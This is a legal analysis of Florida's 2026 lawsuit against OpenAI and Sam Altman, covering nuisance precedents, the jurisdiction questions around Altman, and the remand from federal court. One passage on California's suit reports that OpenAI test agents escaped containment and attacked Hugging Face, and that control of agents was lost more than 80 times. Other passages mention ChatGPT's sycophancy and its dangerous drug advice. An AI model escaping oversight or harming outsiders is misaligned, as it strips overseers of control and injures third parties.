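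State and local governments used nuisance claims against companies that made, distributed and sold opioid painkillers. They argued that the companies had flooded communities with addictive drugs and should pay for treatment and prevention. The resulting settlements were worth more than $50 billion nationally. Florida sued in 2018 and secured more than $3 billion, including $683 million from the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which settled during a trial in 2022. But a company may settle to avoid risking a larger loss, so these payments don't establish that the legal theory was sound.

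Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected that theory in 2021. By five votes to one, it reversed a trial judge's order that the drug maker Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million to address the opioid crisis. The justices reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer usually can't control how people use a product after selling it, and that the company could be held liable for as long as the social problem lasted. They preferred to leave such a broad policy problem to legislators.

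Florida has its own unfavorable precedent in *Penelas v. Arms Technology*. Miami-Dade County sued gun makers, dealers and trade associations in 1999 to recover the costs of gun violence and change how the companies designed and sold firearms. The trial judge dismissed the suit, partly because the companies didn't control the shootings. An appeals court affirmed in 2001, describing the suit as an attempt to regulate firearms "through the medium of the judiciary". The Highlands County judge has to follow that ruling unless a higher court or the appeals court that covers Highlands County has ruled differently.

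Florida can distinguish ChatGPT from a gun. A manufacturer loses control of a gun when it sells it, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change it, monitor conversations and close accounts. This difference answers the objection about control quite well, but not the other objection in *Penelas*, that judges shouldn't redesign an industry's products through an injunction. However, the attorney general has clearer authority than a county to seek an injunction.

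### How states beat the tobacco companies

For four decades, smokers who sued cigarette companies almost never collected anything, partly because juries blamed them for choosing to smoke. In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general instead sued the companies to recover what the state had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Taxpayers hadn't chosen to smoke, so the companies' usual defense was much less effective.

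Florida's legislature made that approach easier the same year by amending its Medicaid recovery law. The companies could no longer defend themselves by arguing that patients had accepted the risk, and the state could use statistics to prove that smoking caused illness. Florida sued in February 1995. The Florida Supreme Court upheld most of the law in 1996, but required the state to identify the patients so that the companies could challenge the claims.

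In August 1997, while lawyers were selecting a jury, the tobacco companies agreed to pay Florida about $11.3 billion over 25 years and take down their billboards. Mississippi had already settled, and Texas and Minnesota followed. The other 46 states reached a joint settlement in November 1998 that was worth an estimated $206 billion over its first 25 years and banned cartoons in cigarette advertising.

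The attorneys general suing OpenAI have themselves compared their cases to the tobacco litigation. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach mentioned the joint efforts against tobacco and opioid companies when his state sued in October 2026. The table breaks the tobacco strategy into six steps.

| Step | Tobacco | OpenAI |
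|---|---|---|
| Obtain internal documents | Leaked papers included a 1963 memo in which a company lawyer called nicotine addictive | Mostly OpenAI's publications and accounts from employees, many of them anonymous |
| Prove concealment | Executives denied under oath in 1994 that nicotine was addictive | OpenAI published several of the risks, though rarely where ordinary users would see them |
| Expose marketing to the young | The cartoon mascot Joe Camel appealed to children | Advertisements told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
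| Claim public costs | States calculated their Medicaid spending on smokers | Florida gives no figure in its nuisance count |
| Hire outside lawyers | Arbitrators awarded Florida's private lawyers about $3.4 billion | Keller Postman is helping Florida; state law now generally caps contingency fees at $50 million |
| Recruit other states | About 40 had sued by the time of the 1998 settlement | At least ten, including Florida, by December 2026 |

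Florida has followed the tobacco precedent fairly closely on youth marketing, outside lawyers and other states. It is mainly short of internal documents, which it may obtain if the case reaches the stage where the two sides exchange evidence.

### Where the comparison fails

Cigarettes harm people who use them exactly as the manufacturer intends, so states could condemn the whole business. Most conversations with ChatGPT are harmless or useful, so an order that made it much less available would hurt those users. Tobacco companies couldn't easily argue that restricting cigarettes would hurt smokers.

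The evidence of causation is also far weaker. By 1995, the US Surgeon General had been warning about smoking and lung cancer for three decades, and researchers could estimate how much of a state's medical spending was due to smoking. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for ChatGPT.

Unlike the tobacco companies, OpenAI has a written record of conversations with its customers. If the state obtained those records, it could identify affected Floridians and see what ChatGPT had told them. That would help meet the kind of requirement the Florida Supreme Court imposed in the Medicaid case.

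A chatbot also produces words, so OpenAI can raise free-speech objections that weren't available to a company defending the design of a cigarette. Florida has no special statute for recovering the public cost of AI. Its lawyers haven't invoked the Medicaid recovery law against OpenAI, and the criminal penalties that Uthmeier proposed in September wouldn't recover that cost.

### The 2026 judgments against Meta

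New Mexico's suit against Meta is a closer comparison than the tobacco litigation because it applied consumer-protection and nuisance law to a digital service that many people find useful. DRG News (2026) reported that in March 2026 a jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties.

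How the jury counted violations may interest Florida's lawyers, since FDUTPA doesn't define what counts as one violation. The judge told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jurors counted 75,000 and applied the maximum $5,000 penalty to each, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

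On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in the same document that Meta had also created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, bringing the total to $942 million, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Lubin (2026), who had been an expert witness in the case, wrote in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* that it was the first time a court had found that a social media platform caused a public nuisance.

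Meta had argued that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but not to stop manufacturing. Biedscheid accepted the analogy and used it against the company, comparing Meta's platforms to the factory, their content to its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children to its pollution. He found that a public right was at stake because the effects had spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

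The evidence on causation in New Mexico's case against Meta was much stronger than what Florida has presented so far. Meta's own 2022 research found signs of problematic use in 18.3 percent of teenage Instagram users. An expert estimated that 26 percent of young New Mexicans with symptoms of depression wouldn't have had them without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies hadn't definitively established that social media causes such harm, but Judge Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive. To make a similar case, Florida would need estimates for ChatGPT specifically and would have to separate the chatbot's effects from those of social media.

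The ruling cites a 1940 case that suits Florida surprisingly well. New Mexico's Supreme Court treated the regular practice of medicine by an unskilled person as a public nuisance because it endangered the whole community. Florida could compare that to ChatGPT's drug advice to Sam Nelson, though OpenAI could answer that a general assistant doesn't claim to be a doctor.

The safeguards Biedscheid ordered include a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. They apply only in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal. Biedscheid avoided ordering Meta to remove particular content, which he recognized as protected by the First Amendment and Section 230. A design order like this would be easier for Florida to defend than an order governing the content of ChatGPT's responses.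 But in the worst examples the alleged harm comes from ChatGPT's words, so design is harder to separate from content than it is with a feature such as infinite scroll.

In March 2026, the day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $6 million in total. The verdict suggests that jurors may accept a negligence claim based on addictive design. It helps the state less with the problem of suing over other people's injuries, because the woman sued over her own.

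In October, another New Mexico case showed how large penalties can become. A jury had found that Meta misled Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and counted 43,899,720 willful violations. At up to $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was about $219 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation. Florida's maximum per violation is twice New Mexico's, but a judge there would have similar reasons not to impose it millions of times.

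Levy reported that Meta's August settlement with nearly every state ended a trial over teenagers' social media addiction. So Meta may have settled because it feared more verdicts like those in March.

### The states that followed Florida

On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states filed separately in their own courts but used the same outside lawyers, and that large passages of their complaints are identical. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which also reported that the Canadian province of British Columbia had sued in September.

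The eight states make many of the same allegations as Florida, including that OpenAI falsely claimed ChatGPT was safe, that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data. Montana also sued under its privacy law, and Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Each attorney general who sues separately can use local law and seek a local jury. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said he wanted Nebraska parents to decide what harm their state had suffered, Opsahl reported. Separate suits also give the states several chances at a favorable ruling, although an early defeat could help OpenAI in the other cases. OpenAI responded that it wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

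California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). His case is about OpenAI's testing of new models rather than harm to ChatGPT users. In July 2026, agents running on experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

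California's nuisance claim fits the traditional doctrine better than Florida's does. OpenAI was running its own tests of the agents when they attacked outsiders, so it can't argue that a customer misused something it had sold. The internet is also easier to describe as a shared resource than one person's conversation with a chatbot. But a victory for Bonta on those facts would help Florida only to a limited extent with Count X, which depends on what ChatGPT said to its users.

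## Sam Altman as a personal defendant

All but one of Florida's ten counts name Sam Altman as well as the five OpenAI entities; the exception is Count IX, for fraud. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold him personally liable for what it calls his "utter disregard for the risk to human life". On the day he sued, Attorney General Uthmeier said that Altman and the company could owe billions of dollars in penalties, NPR reported.

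A corporation's officers aren't normally liable for its wrongs. To win against Altman, the state must show that a Florida court has jurisdiction over him, though he lives in California. It must also show that he took part in the wrongs himself, or knew of them and had the authority to stop them. Both questions depend on specific acts, but Florida's lawyers give much more space to his reputation.

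### What Florida says he did

| Alleged act | Source the state gives | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production | None | None specific, because the state names no feature |
| Overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o | None | News reports describe a rushed launch, but not this decision |
| Told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it hadn't approved them all, and didn't mention a release that had skipped a required review | None for this passage | Helen Toner, a former director, has said he misinformed the board about safety |
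| Said in 2023 that lawyers had excused a new model from safety review | The New Yorker | Sworn testimony from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer |

The last allegation has the best support. When someone asked OpenAI's general counsel about the supposed legal advice, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati testified that Altman had told her that lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the safety board, and that she didn't believe him. Florida's lawyers say he told OpenAI's president, who was Greg Brockman. They probably confused Brockman with Murati, though Altman may have told both.

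These episodes date from 2022 and 2023, before GPT-4o existed, while the deaths in the state's main examples happened in 2025. Misinforming a director is also different from misleading a customer. Florida would have to show that a better-informed board would have delayed or changed a product, and that the delay or change would have protected someone in the state.

Altman's posts on X connect him to ChatGPT's behavior more directly, but Florida's lawyers don't use them. In April 2025 he wrote that recent updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promised fixes. That October he announced that OpenAI would relax restrictions it had adopted over mental health concerns. The posts show that he knew of the problems and spoke for the company about them, though they don't prove who made the decisions.

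### Loopt, Y Combinator and The New Yorker

Most of the state's account of Altman concerns his honesty. It begins with Loopt, the location-sharing company he co-founded, where employees twice tried to remove him for behavior they described as deceptive and chaotic. Loopt sold for $43.4 million in 2012, and the state says the app had only about 500 daily users by then. Altman said the number was a hundred times higher but, according to the state, never provided the proof he had promised.

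In 2014, Altman became president of Y Combinator, which invests in startups. Partners complained that he put his own projects, including OpenAI, ahead of the job, and the state says the firm asked him to resign in 2019. Its founder, Paul Graham, allegedly told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Florida's lawyers leave out Graham's public statement in 2024 that the firm had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between it and OpenAI.

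The passage on Altman's management in Florida's complaint has 32 footnotes, and 21 of them cite one New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published on April 6, 2026. Only three of the 32 cite sources for sworn testimony. Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people with firsthand knowledge of Altman's conduct, so the article reflects more than one rival's grievance. But a magazine's account of what people said is hearsay, and some of the most damaging remarks come from people the state doesn't name. Florida needs testimony from those people, or their documents, in court.

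Even with live witnesses, a judge might exclude much of this. Florida's evidence code generally doesn't let a party use evidence of someone's bad character to suggest that he acted badly on another occasion, but it does allow evidence of earlier acts for narrower purposes, such as proving knowledge or ruling out a mistake. Employees' complaints about Loopt have almost no bearing on what Altman knew about ChatGPT. False statements about OpenAI's safety reviews are more likely to be admitted, because they could show that he knew the company was skipping its own checks.

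### The November 2023 dismissal

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Florida's lawyers omit "consistently" when quoting this, which makes the accusation broader than it was. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had sent other directors memos accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

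Microsoft offered Altman a job, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him, and he was chief executive again within five days. Sutskever said in a deposition that he had expected OpenAI to collapse if Altman did not return. Altman's return is therefore better evidence of how much the company depended on him than of whether the directors were right about his honesty.

Toner has also said that the board learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That may be the most relevant detail of the episode, since it concerns the product Florida is suing over, but the state's lawyers don't mention it.

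They also omit the result of the investigation that followed, which the departing directors had insisted on and the law firm WilmerHale carried out. In March 2024 OpenAI said the review had found that the firing came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. If that is correct, the dismissal is poor evidence that Altman endangered the public. The state can partly answer this, because people close to the inquiry told The New Yorker that nobody wrote a report, and without one outsiders can't check OpenAI's summary. Altman said he believed that the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called that a lie.

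### Musk v. OpenAI

Witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit made some of these accusations under oath. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024, alleging that the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified about the decision to fire Altman, Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley described a "toxic culture of lying". In recorded testimony, Murati said she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

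Altman answered some of this on the stand, where he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". He also attacked Musk's motives, testifying that Musk had sought control of OpenAI and wanted it to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers said Musk sued to damage a competitor of his own AI company.

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and they did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported. Neither Altman nor Florida, which sued two weeks later, can use the verdict to show whether the jury believed him.

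Florida can generally use Altman's testimony from the Oakland trial against him, because the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a party's statements when the opposing side offers them. Other witnesses' testimony is harder to reuse, but Florida may be able to use it if the witness is unavailable, since Altman's lawyers had a chance to question that witness in Oakland. The larger limitation is that the trial was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the lawyers had little reason to ask what Altman knew about suicidal teenagers.

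### Whether a Florida court can reach him

A court can't order a defendant to pay or do anything unless it has personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over that defendant. The September ruling that returned the case to Highlands County (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*) resolved only whether a federal or a state court should hear the claims. It didn't give the state judge personal jurisdiction over Altman.

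Florida courts use a two-step test to decide whether they can hear a case against an out-of-state defendant. The state must first show that the defendant did something listed in Florida's long-arm statute, which covers people outside Florida who do business or commit wrongs there. It must then show that he had enough contact with Florida to expect a lawsuit there, as the US Constitution requires. A defendant can challenge the state's allegations with a sworn statement, and the state must then answer with its own evidence. If the two accounts conflict, the judge holds a hearing. Altman has to object to the court's jurisdiction in his first response to the suit or lose the objection.

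Altman's main argument would be the corporate shield doctrine, which the Florida Supreme Court adopted in *Doe v. Thompson* (1993). In 1987 an attacker sexually assaulted a clerk working alone at night in a Florida convenience store owned by the Southland Corporation. She sued Southland's chief executive, Jere Thompson, a Texan, for gross negligence over the store's security. Justice Shaw, writing for the court, held that Thompson's position did not bring him within the reach of Florida's courts, because the clerk had sued him over work he did for the company. Thompson had said in a deposition that "the buck stops here", but the court wanted evidence that he had personally done something in Florida.

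Altman publicly apologized to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April 2026, as NPR mentioned, but a chief executive can accept responsibility for his company without having made the decision that caused the harm.

Shaw noted an exception for officers who commit fraud or other intentional misconduct. Later courts have read it narrowly, and one of those decisions is a particular problem for Florida. Judge Stargel (2024) wrote *Ian David Harrison v. Nc3 Systems, Inc.* for the Sixth District Court of Appeal, which hears appeals from Highlands County. A cannabis company had lost $527,901 in a failed payment system and sued a Georgia man who was a technical officer of one of the firms involved. His business partner recalled him coming to Florida for at least 10 to 12 meetings. The court still ordered him dismissed from the case, because he had made those trips for his firm and nobody had shown that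 he committed an intentional wrong "expressly aimed at" Florida.

A trial judge in Highlands County has to follow that decision. It does not rule out suits over careless acts that an executive commits while physically in Florida, but the state does not describe anything Altman did there, so the negligence counts against him seem likely to fail at this stage. Florida's best chance is Count III, in which it alleges that the defendants knew their statements about ChatGPT were false. It can point out that its alleged victims include Floridians, whereas the cannabis company was Californian. But Altman made decisions about ChatGPT for users everywhere, and a judge may not accept that a worldwide product is "expressly aimed at" one state. Florida's lawyers also left him out of the fraud count, the claim that most obviously fits the exception.

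Uthmeier's office has lost this argument before. It sued Joseph Rensin, chief executive of BlueHippo, under FDUTPA over sales of computers and other electronics (Van Nortwick, 2009, *Rensin v. State, Office of the Attorney General*). The trial judge kept Rensin in the case, but an appeals court reversed because the state's documents did not establish a basis for jurisdiction, Courthouse News reported. The office had earlier sued four employees of the hotel company Wyndham under the same act, and they too invoked the corporate shield (Justia, 2003).

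The doctrine protects people who act for an employer's benefit rather than their own, so Altman's finances may matter too. Florida alleges that he "personally and directly benefited" from the decisions about ChatGPT but doesn't explain how. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. He has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI, and the state might have an argument if it could link those investments to ChatGPT.

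### Whether he would be liable

Jurisdiction and liability are separate questions. Shaw acknowledged that the store clerk might have a valid claim against Thompson, but said a Florida court could not hear it. If Altman wins on jurisdiction, the case against OpenAI will continue without him, and Florida could still try to sue him in California.

A corporate officer is liable for wrongs he personally commits, even on the company's behalf, but not merely because he is an officer. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeals court held that a plaintiff suing an individual under FDUTPA must allege that the individual directly participated in the improper dealings. Federal courts apply a broader test in the FTC's cases, which Florida courts treat as guidance. Under that test, an individual can be liable if he took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it, but a court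 can make him pay only if he also knew something about it.

Florida's lawyers seem to have written their allegations with both tests in mind. They say Altman "actively and personally participated" in the conduct and "controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" it. His authority would be easy to prove, but direct participation is harder because the only sales claim they attribute to him is that GPT-5 is like a team of Ph.D.-level experts, which a judge may dismiss as puffery. They attribute the more specific promises about teenagers' safety to OpenAI's LinkedIn page.

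The other counts vary in how well they apply to Altman personally. Florida's Supreme Court has allowed a claim of gross negligence against an officer whose failure to provide a safe workplace led to an employee's death, so Altman has no general immunity from Count VI. If records confirmed that he refused his staff's request for more testing, that refusal would be a personal act. Strict liability is harder to apply to him because it ordinarily covers the businesses that make and sell a product, not the people who run them.

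### Zuckerberg and Character.AI's founders

Plaintiffs have had little success with similar claims against Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In November 2024 Gonzalez Rogers, the judge who later presided over Musk's trial, dismissed claims that Zuckerberg was personally responsible for concealing the dangers of Meta's platforms to children. She found that his control of the company was not enough without specific evidence that he had taken part in the concealment. New Mexico also named Zuckerberg in its lawsuit against Meta. The judge in that case removed him as a defendant in 2024, but the state still won against the company.

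Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI also named its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. They argued that the federal court in Orlando lacked jurisdiction over them, and the judge let Garcia gather evidence on that question. The founders joined the settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were responsible.

Adam Raine's parents have an advantage over Florida because they sued Altman in California, where he lives, so he can't raise the same objection to jurisdiction. If any court decides what he personally did about GPT-4o, it may well be one in San Francisco.

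### What naming him changes

Florida could probably question Altman under oath even if he weren't a defendant, because he runs the companies it is suing. A 2021 Florida rule lets senior executives avoid a deposition if they have no unique personal knowledge of the dispute, but allegations about Altman's own decisions make that harder for him to claim. Zuckerberg had to testify in Los Angeles in a case that didn't name him. Contesting jurisdiction could bring Altman's questioning forward, since Thompson had to give a deposition on that issue before he won on it, but the questions would be limited to Altman's dealings with Florida.

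Naming Altman may increase the pressure to settle. He could need his own lawyers, and his interests could conflict with OpenAI's if the company's best defense were that he had ignored its safety staff. OpenAI can probably pay his legal costs, because Delaware law lets companies do so for officers who acted in good faith. Companies also buy insurance for their executives, but these policies often exclude bodily injury, some penalties and proven fraud. Florida has little need for money from Altman or his insurer to collect a judgment, since the state puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion.

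The September request for a temporary injunction also covers Altman, Law360 reported, although he had backed calls that month for a slowdown in AI development. An order against OpenAI would normally bind its officers anyway, so one against Altman himself would matter mainly if he left and built similar models elsewhere.

There is a fairly strong case that Florida named Altman for publicity, since suing a famous executive attracts attention. Florida's lawyers quote his remarks about keeping guns, gold and gas masks in case AI attacks, though those remarks have nothing to do with how OpenAI tested ChatGPT. They seek no remedy from him that they don't also seek from OpenAI, and they give no source for their most important accusation against him.

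Florida may have reasons other than politics for suing Altman personally. The Raines, who weren't running for office, named him in their lawsuit nine months earlier. Consumer regulators also regularly sue executives, partly to stop them from escaping an order by starting another company. If internal records confirmed the claim that Altman overruled his safety staff, that would justify suing him. Until Florida produces such records, he is more useful to the state as a witness than as a defendant.

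## June to September 2026: to federal court and back

Florida and OpenAI spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it from Highlands County to the federal court in Fort Pierce on July 2, 2026, and by September 10 Judge Aileen Cannon had sent it back. The two sides argued mainly about Count IV, in which the state accuses OpenAI of breaking COPPA, the federal children's privacy law.

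### Why each side cared

When a state sues a company, the company usually prefers federal court. Federal judges hold office for life, while Florida's circuit judges face election every six years. A federal judge dismisses a suit if the alleged facts don't make the claim plausible, a test that Florida's courts haven't adopted. Either court could have given Florida the jury it demanded, but the federal court in Fort Pierce draws jurors from four counties besides Highlands. Some traditional differences have narrowed since Florida changed its rules. In 2021, for instance, it adopted the federal standard for deciding a case without a trial.

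A federal case can also end up outside Florida. The state's 2023 suit against Meta began in federal court in Tampa and joined similar cases before a judge in California. When Florida asked for the case to return to Tampa for trial, the judge ruled that the Tampa court had no jurisdiction, because suits under COPPA generally belong where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*. She told the state to refile in a suitable court, such as one in northern California. That probably helps explain why Florida sued OpenAI under the state's own consumer-protection law and used COPPA only as a standard.

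New Mexico's case against Meta shows what a state can gain by staying in state court. While Cannon was still considering Florida's case, Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* pointed out that New Mexico had kept its state-law case out of federal court and won both a jury penalty and a nuisance order.

### The route that was closed

OpenAI couldn't use diversity of citizenship, the basis most companies rely on when they move a case to federal court. Diversity covers disputes over more than $75,000 between citizens of different states, and a state is not a citizen of any state. It therefore didn't matter that Altman lives in California or that all five companies have their main offices there. Vandana Joshi did use diversity to sue OpenAI in federal court over her husband's death.

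OpenAI also couldn't move the case to federal court as a "mass action", in which 100 or more people want to try their claims together. A 2005 law lets defendants move some mass actions, but the US Supreme Court unanimously held in 2014 that a suit with a state as its only plaintiff isn't one, even if the state is seeking money for its residents. OpenAI therefore needed a federal question, meaning a claim that arises under federal law. One such claim would have been enough, because a federal court with power over one claim can usually hear closely related state claims too.

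### The arguments over Count IV

In Count IV, Florida treats alleged violations of COPPA as violations of FDUTPA. OpenAI argued that a court would therefore have to interpret COPPA to decide the count. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI also called the application of COPPA to "artificial intelligence research services" a novel question.

The Florida Attorney General's Office had prepared for this in its complaint by disavowing any federal claim and saying it cited federal statutes only "to underscore public policy and standards". In Count IV, it repeated that it was not suing under its power to enforce COPPA.

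On July 10, Florida asked Cannon to remand the case. Its lawyers argued that they had pleaded only Florida law, that COPPA was one of several theories, and that many of the alleged practices, such as poor testing and missing warnings, had nothing to do with children's data. They also asked her to make OpenAI pay the state's costs and legal fees, WQCS reported. They called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused it of trying to delay the case, Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

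Some of Florida's arguments for returning the case to state court were weaker than they sounded. A disclaimer can't settle whether the case belongs in federal court, because a judge has to look at what the state must prove. Count IV alleges that OpenAI violated FDUTPA by violating COPPA, which goes beyond borrowing a standard from COPPA. Pointing to practices unrelated to children's data doesn't help Florida much either if one federal claim is enough to move the whole case.

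Florida had a better argument within Count IV itself, where it also alleges that OpenAI's data collection meets the general test for unfairness used in Count I. If the state could win on that basis without proving a breach of COPPA, the count wouldn't depend on federal law. However, nearly every specific act it lists in the count is a breach of a COPPA rule, so this alternative is rather weak.

### When a state claim raises a federal question

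Courts generally let plaintiffs choose which claims to bring. If plaintiffs have both a state and a federal claim, they can leave out the federal one and stay in state court, even if the defendant raises a federal defense.

The classic example is a 1908 case. A railroad had given Erasmus and Annie Mottley free passes for life after a train accident, then stopped honoring them because Congress had banned free travel. The Mottleys sued for breach of contract and argued that the ban didn't apply to them. The only real dispute was about federal law, but the Supreme Court held that the case didn't belong in federal court, because the Mottleys' claim was an ordinary contract claim and federal law came in only through the railroad's defense.

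In Count IV, unlike in the Mottleys' claim, the federal issue is part of what the plaintiff has to prove. The Supreme Court has developed a narrow exception for some claims of this kind, mainly in three cases.

In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families sued a drug company in an Ohio court over birth defects they blamed on a medicine for morning sickness. They argued that the company had broken a federal labeling law and should therefore be presumed negligent. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the case did not belong in federal court. Congress had not allowed private lawsuits under the labeling law, and the majority thought it would make little sense for federal courts to hear the same accusation as part of a state claim.

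In *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), by contrast, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case into federal court. The federal tax agency had seized a company's land and sold it to pay a tax debt. The company sued the buyer under state property law, arguing that the agency had notified it of the seizure in the wrong way. The Court accepted the case because it depended on the meaning of a federal tax law, the government had a strong interest in being able to sell seized property, and few property disputes raise such an issue.

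In *Gunn v. Minton* (2013), an inventor who had lost a patent case sued his former lawyers for malpractice. To win, he had to show that a better argument about patent law would have succeeded. The justices unanimously left this dispute to the state courts, because the answer mattered to the inventor and his lawyers but would not affect the patent, which was already invalid. They also set out four requirements, all of which a state claim must meet to qualify as federal.

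| Requirement | How Count IV compares |
|---|---|
| The plaintiff must have to prove a point of federal law | Probably met, unless the general unfairness test is a real alternative |
| The two sides must actually dispute that point | Probably met, since OpenAI considers the application of COPPA to AI an open question |
| The point must matter to the federal legal system as a whole | Doubtful, because much depends on what OpenAI knew about particular children |
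| Federal courts must be able to hear the claim without upsetting the division of work that Congress intended | Doubtful, because many state consumer-protection claims borrow federal standards |

OpenAI's point about novelty was relevant to the third requirement, but the Supreme Court had dealt with a similar point in *Gunn*. It reasoned that if a new question of federal law is important, it will probably come up in a case that belongs in federal court anyway. The same is true of COPPA, because the Federal Trade Commission, or a state suing under COPPA itself, could ask a federal judge whether the law covers chatbots.

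OpenAI had a stronger argument on the fourth requirement. Congress authorized state attorneys general to enforce COPPA, but only in federal court and generally only after notifying the FTC. Florida avoided both conditions by pleading a state claim, and OpenAI could argue that this upset the arrangement Congress had made. Florida could answer that COPPA doesn't prohibit states from enforcing similar rules of their own, and that federal courts would fill up with ordinary consumer disputes if every state claim that borrowed a federal standard could be moved there.

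### Complete and ordinary preemption

Cannon also had to consider whether COPPA displaced Florida's claim so thoroughly that only a federal claim remained. This is called complete preemption, and it is an exception to the plaintiff's right to choose. The court treats the plaintiff's state claim as a federal one, and the defendant can then move it to federal court.

The Supreme Court has recognized complete preemption in only three areas: employee benefit plans, labor contracts and the interest that national banks charge. In each, it concluded that Congress wanted a federal claim to replace any state claim over the same conduct. COPPA is hard to read that way because it bars states from imposing liability "inconsistent" with its own rules, which implies that they may impose liability consistent with them. In 2022, the federal appeals court in San Francisco accepted that reading in a case about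 Google's tracking of children on YouTube, holding that families could sue under state law over conduct that COPPA also prohibits.

Ordinary preemption is much more common. It is a defense, so it can defeat a state claim but can't move it to another court. If Florida demanded that OpenAI get a parent's consent where COPPA makes an exception, OpenAI could argue that the federal exception overrides the state's demand. A state judge in Highlands County would decide that question, as with the Mottleys' free passes, and could dismiss that part of the suit.

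### Judge Cannon's order

The written arguments were complete on July 31. Cannon ruled sometime between August 21, when the matter was still pending, and September 10, when Mealey's reported the remand. She held that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a violation of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply.

*Merrell Dow* and *Gunn* both favored Florida, and the argument for complete preemption was weak. President Trump appointed Cannon in 2020 and later endorsed Uthmeier, but a judge with no connection to either man could easily have reached the same decision.

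There is no report that she ordered OpenAI to pay Florida's legal fees. Under a 2005 Supreme Court decision, a judge should normally award fees only if the company had no objectively reasonable basis for moving the case to federal court. "Frivolous" seems too strong for the argument about Count IV, because the state built that count around a federal statute and the four-part test leaves room for disagreement. The word is a fairer description of the argument for complete preemption.

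A federal judge had earlier returned another suit against OpenAI, a Georgia radio host's defamation case, to state court without making the company pay fees, according to Law360's *OpenAI Ducks Fees As Ga. Defamation Suit Is Remanded*. OpenAI won that case before a state judge in 2025.

### What the order left open

Cannon ruled only on whether her court could hear the case. She did not decide whether COPPA covers ChatGPT, whether OpenAI knowingly collected data from young children, or whether any of Florida's ten counts is legally sound. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that COPPA or another federal law overrides the state's claims, and it can raise the First Amendment and Section 230, because state judges must apply federal law too.

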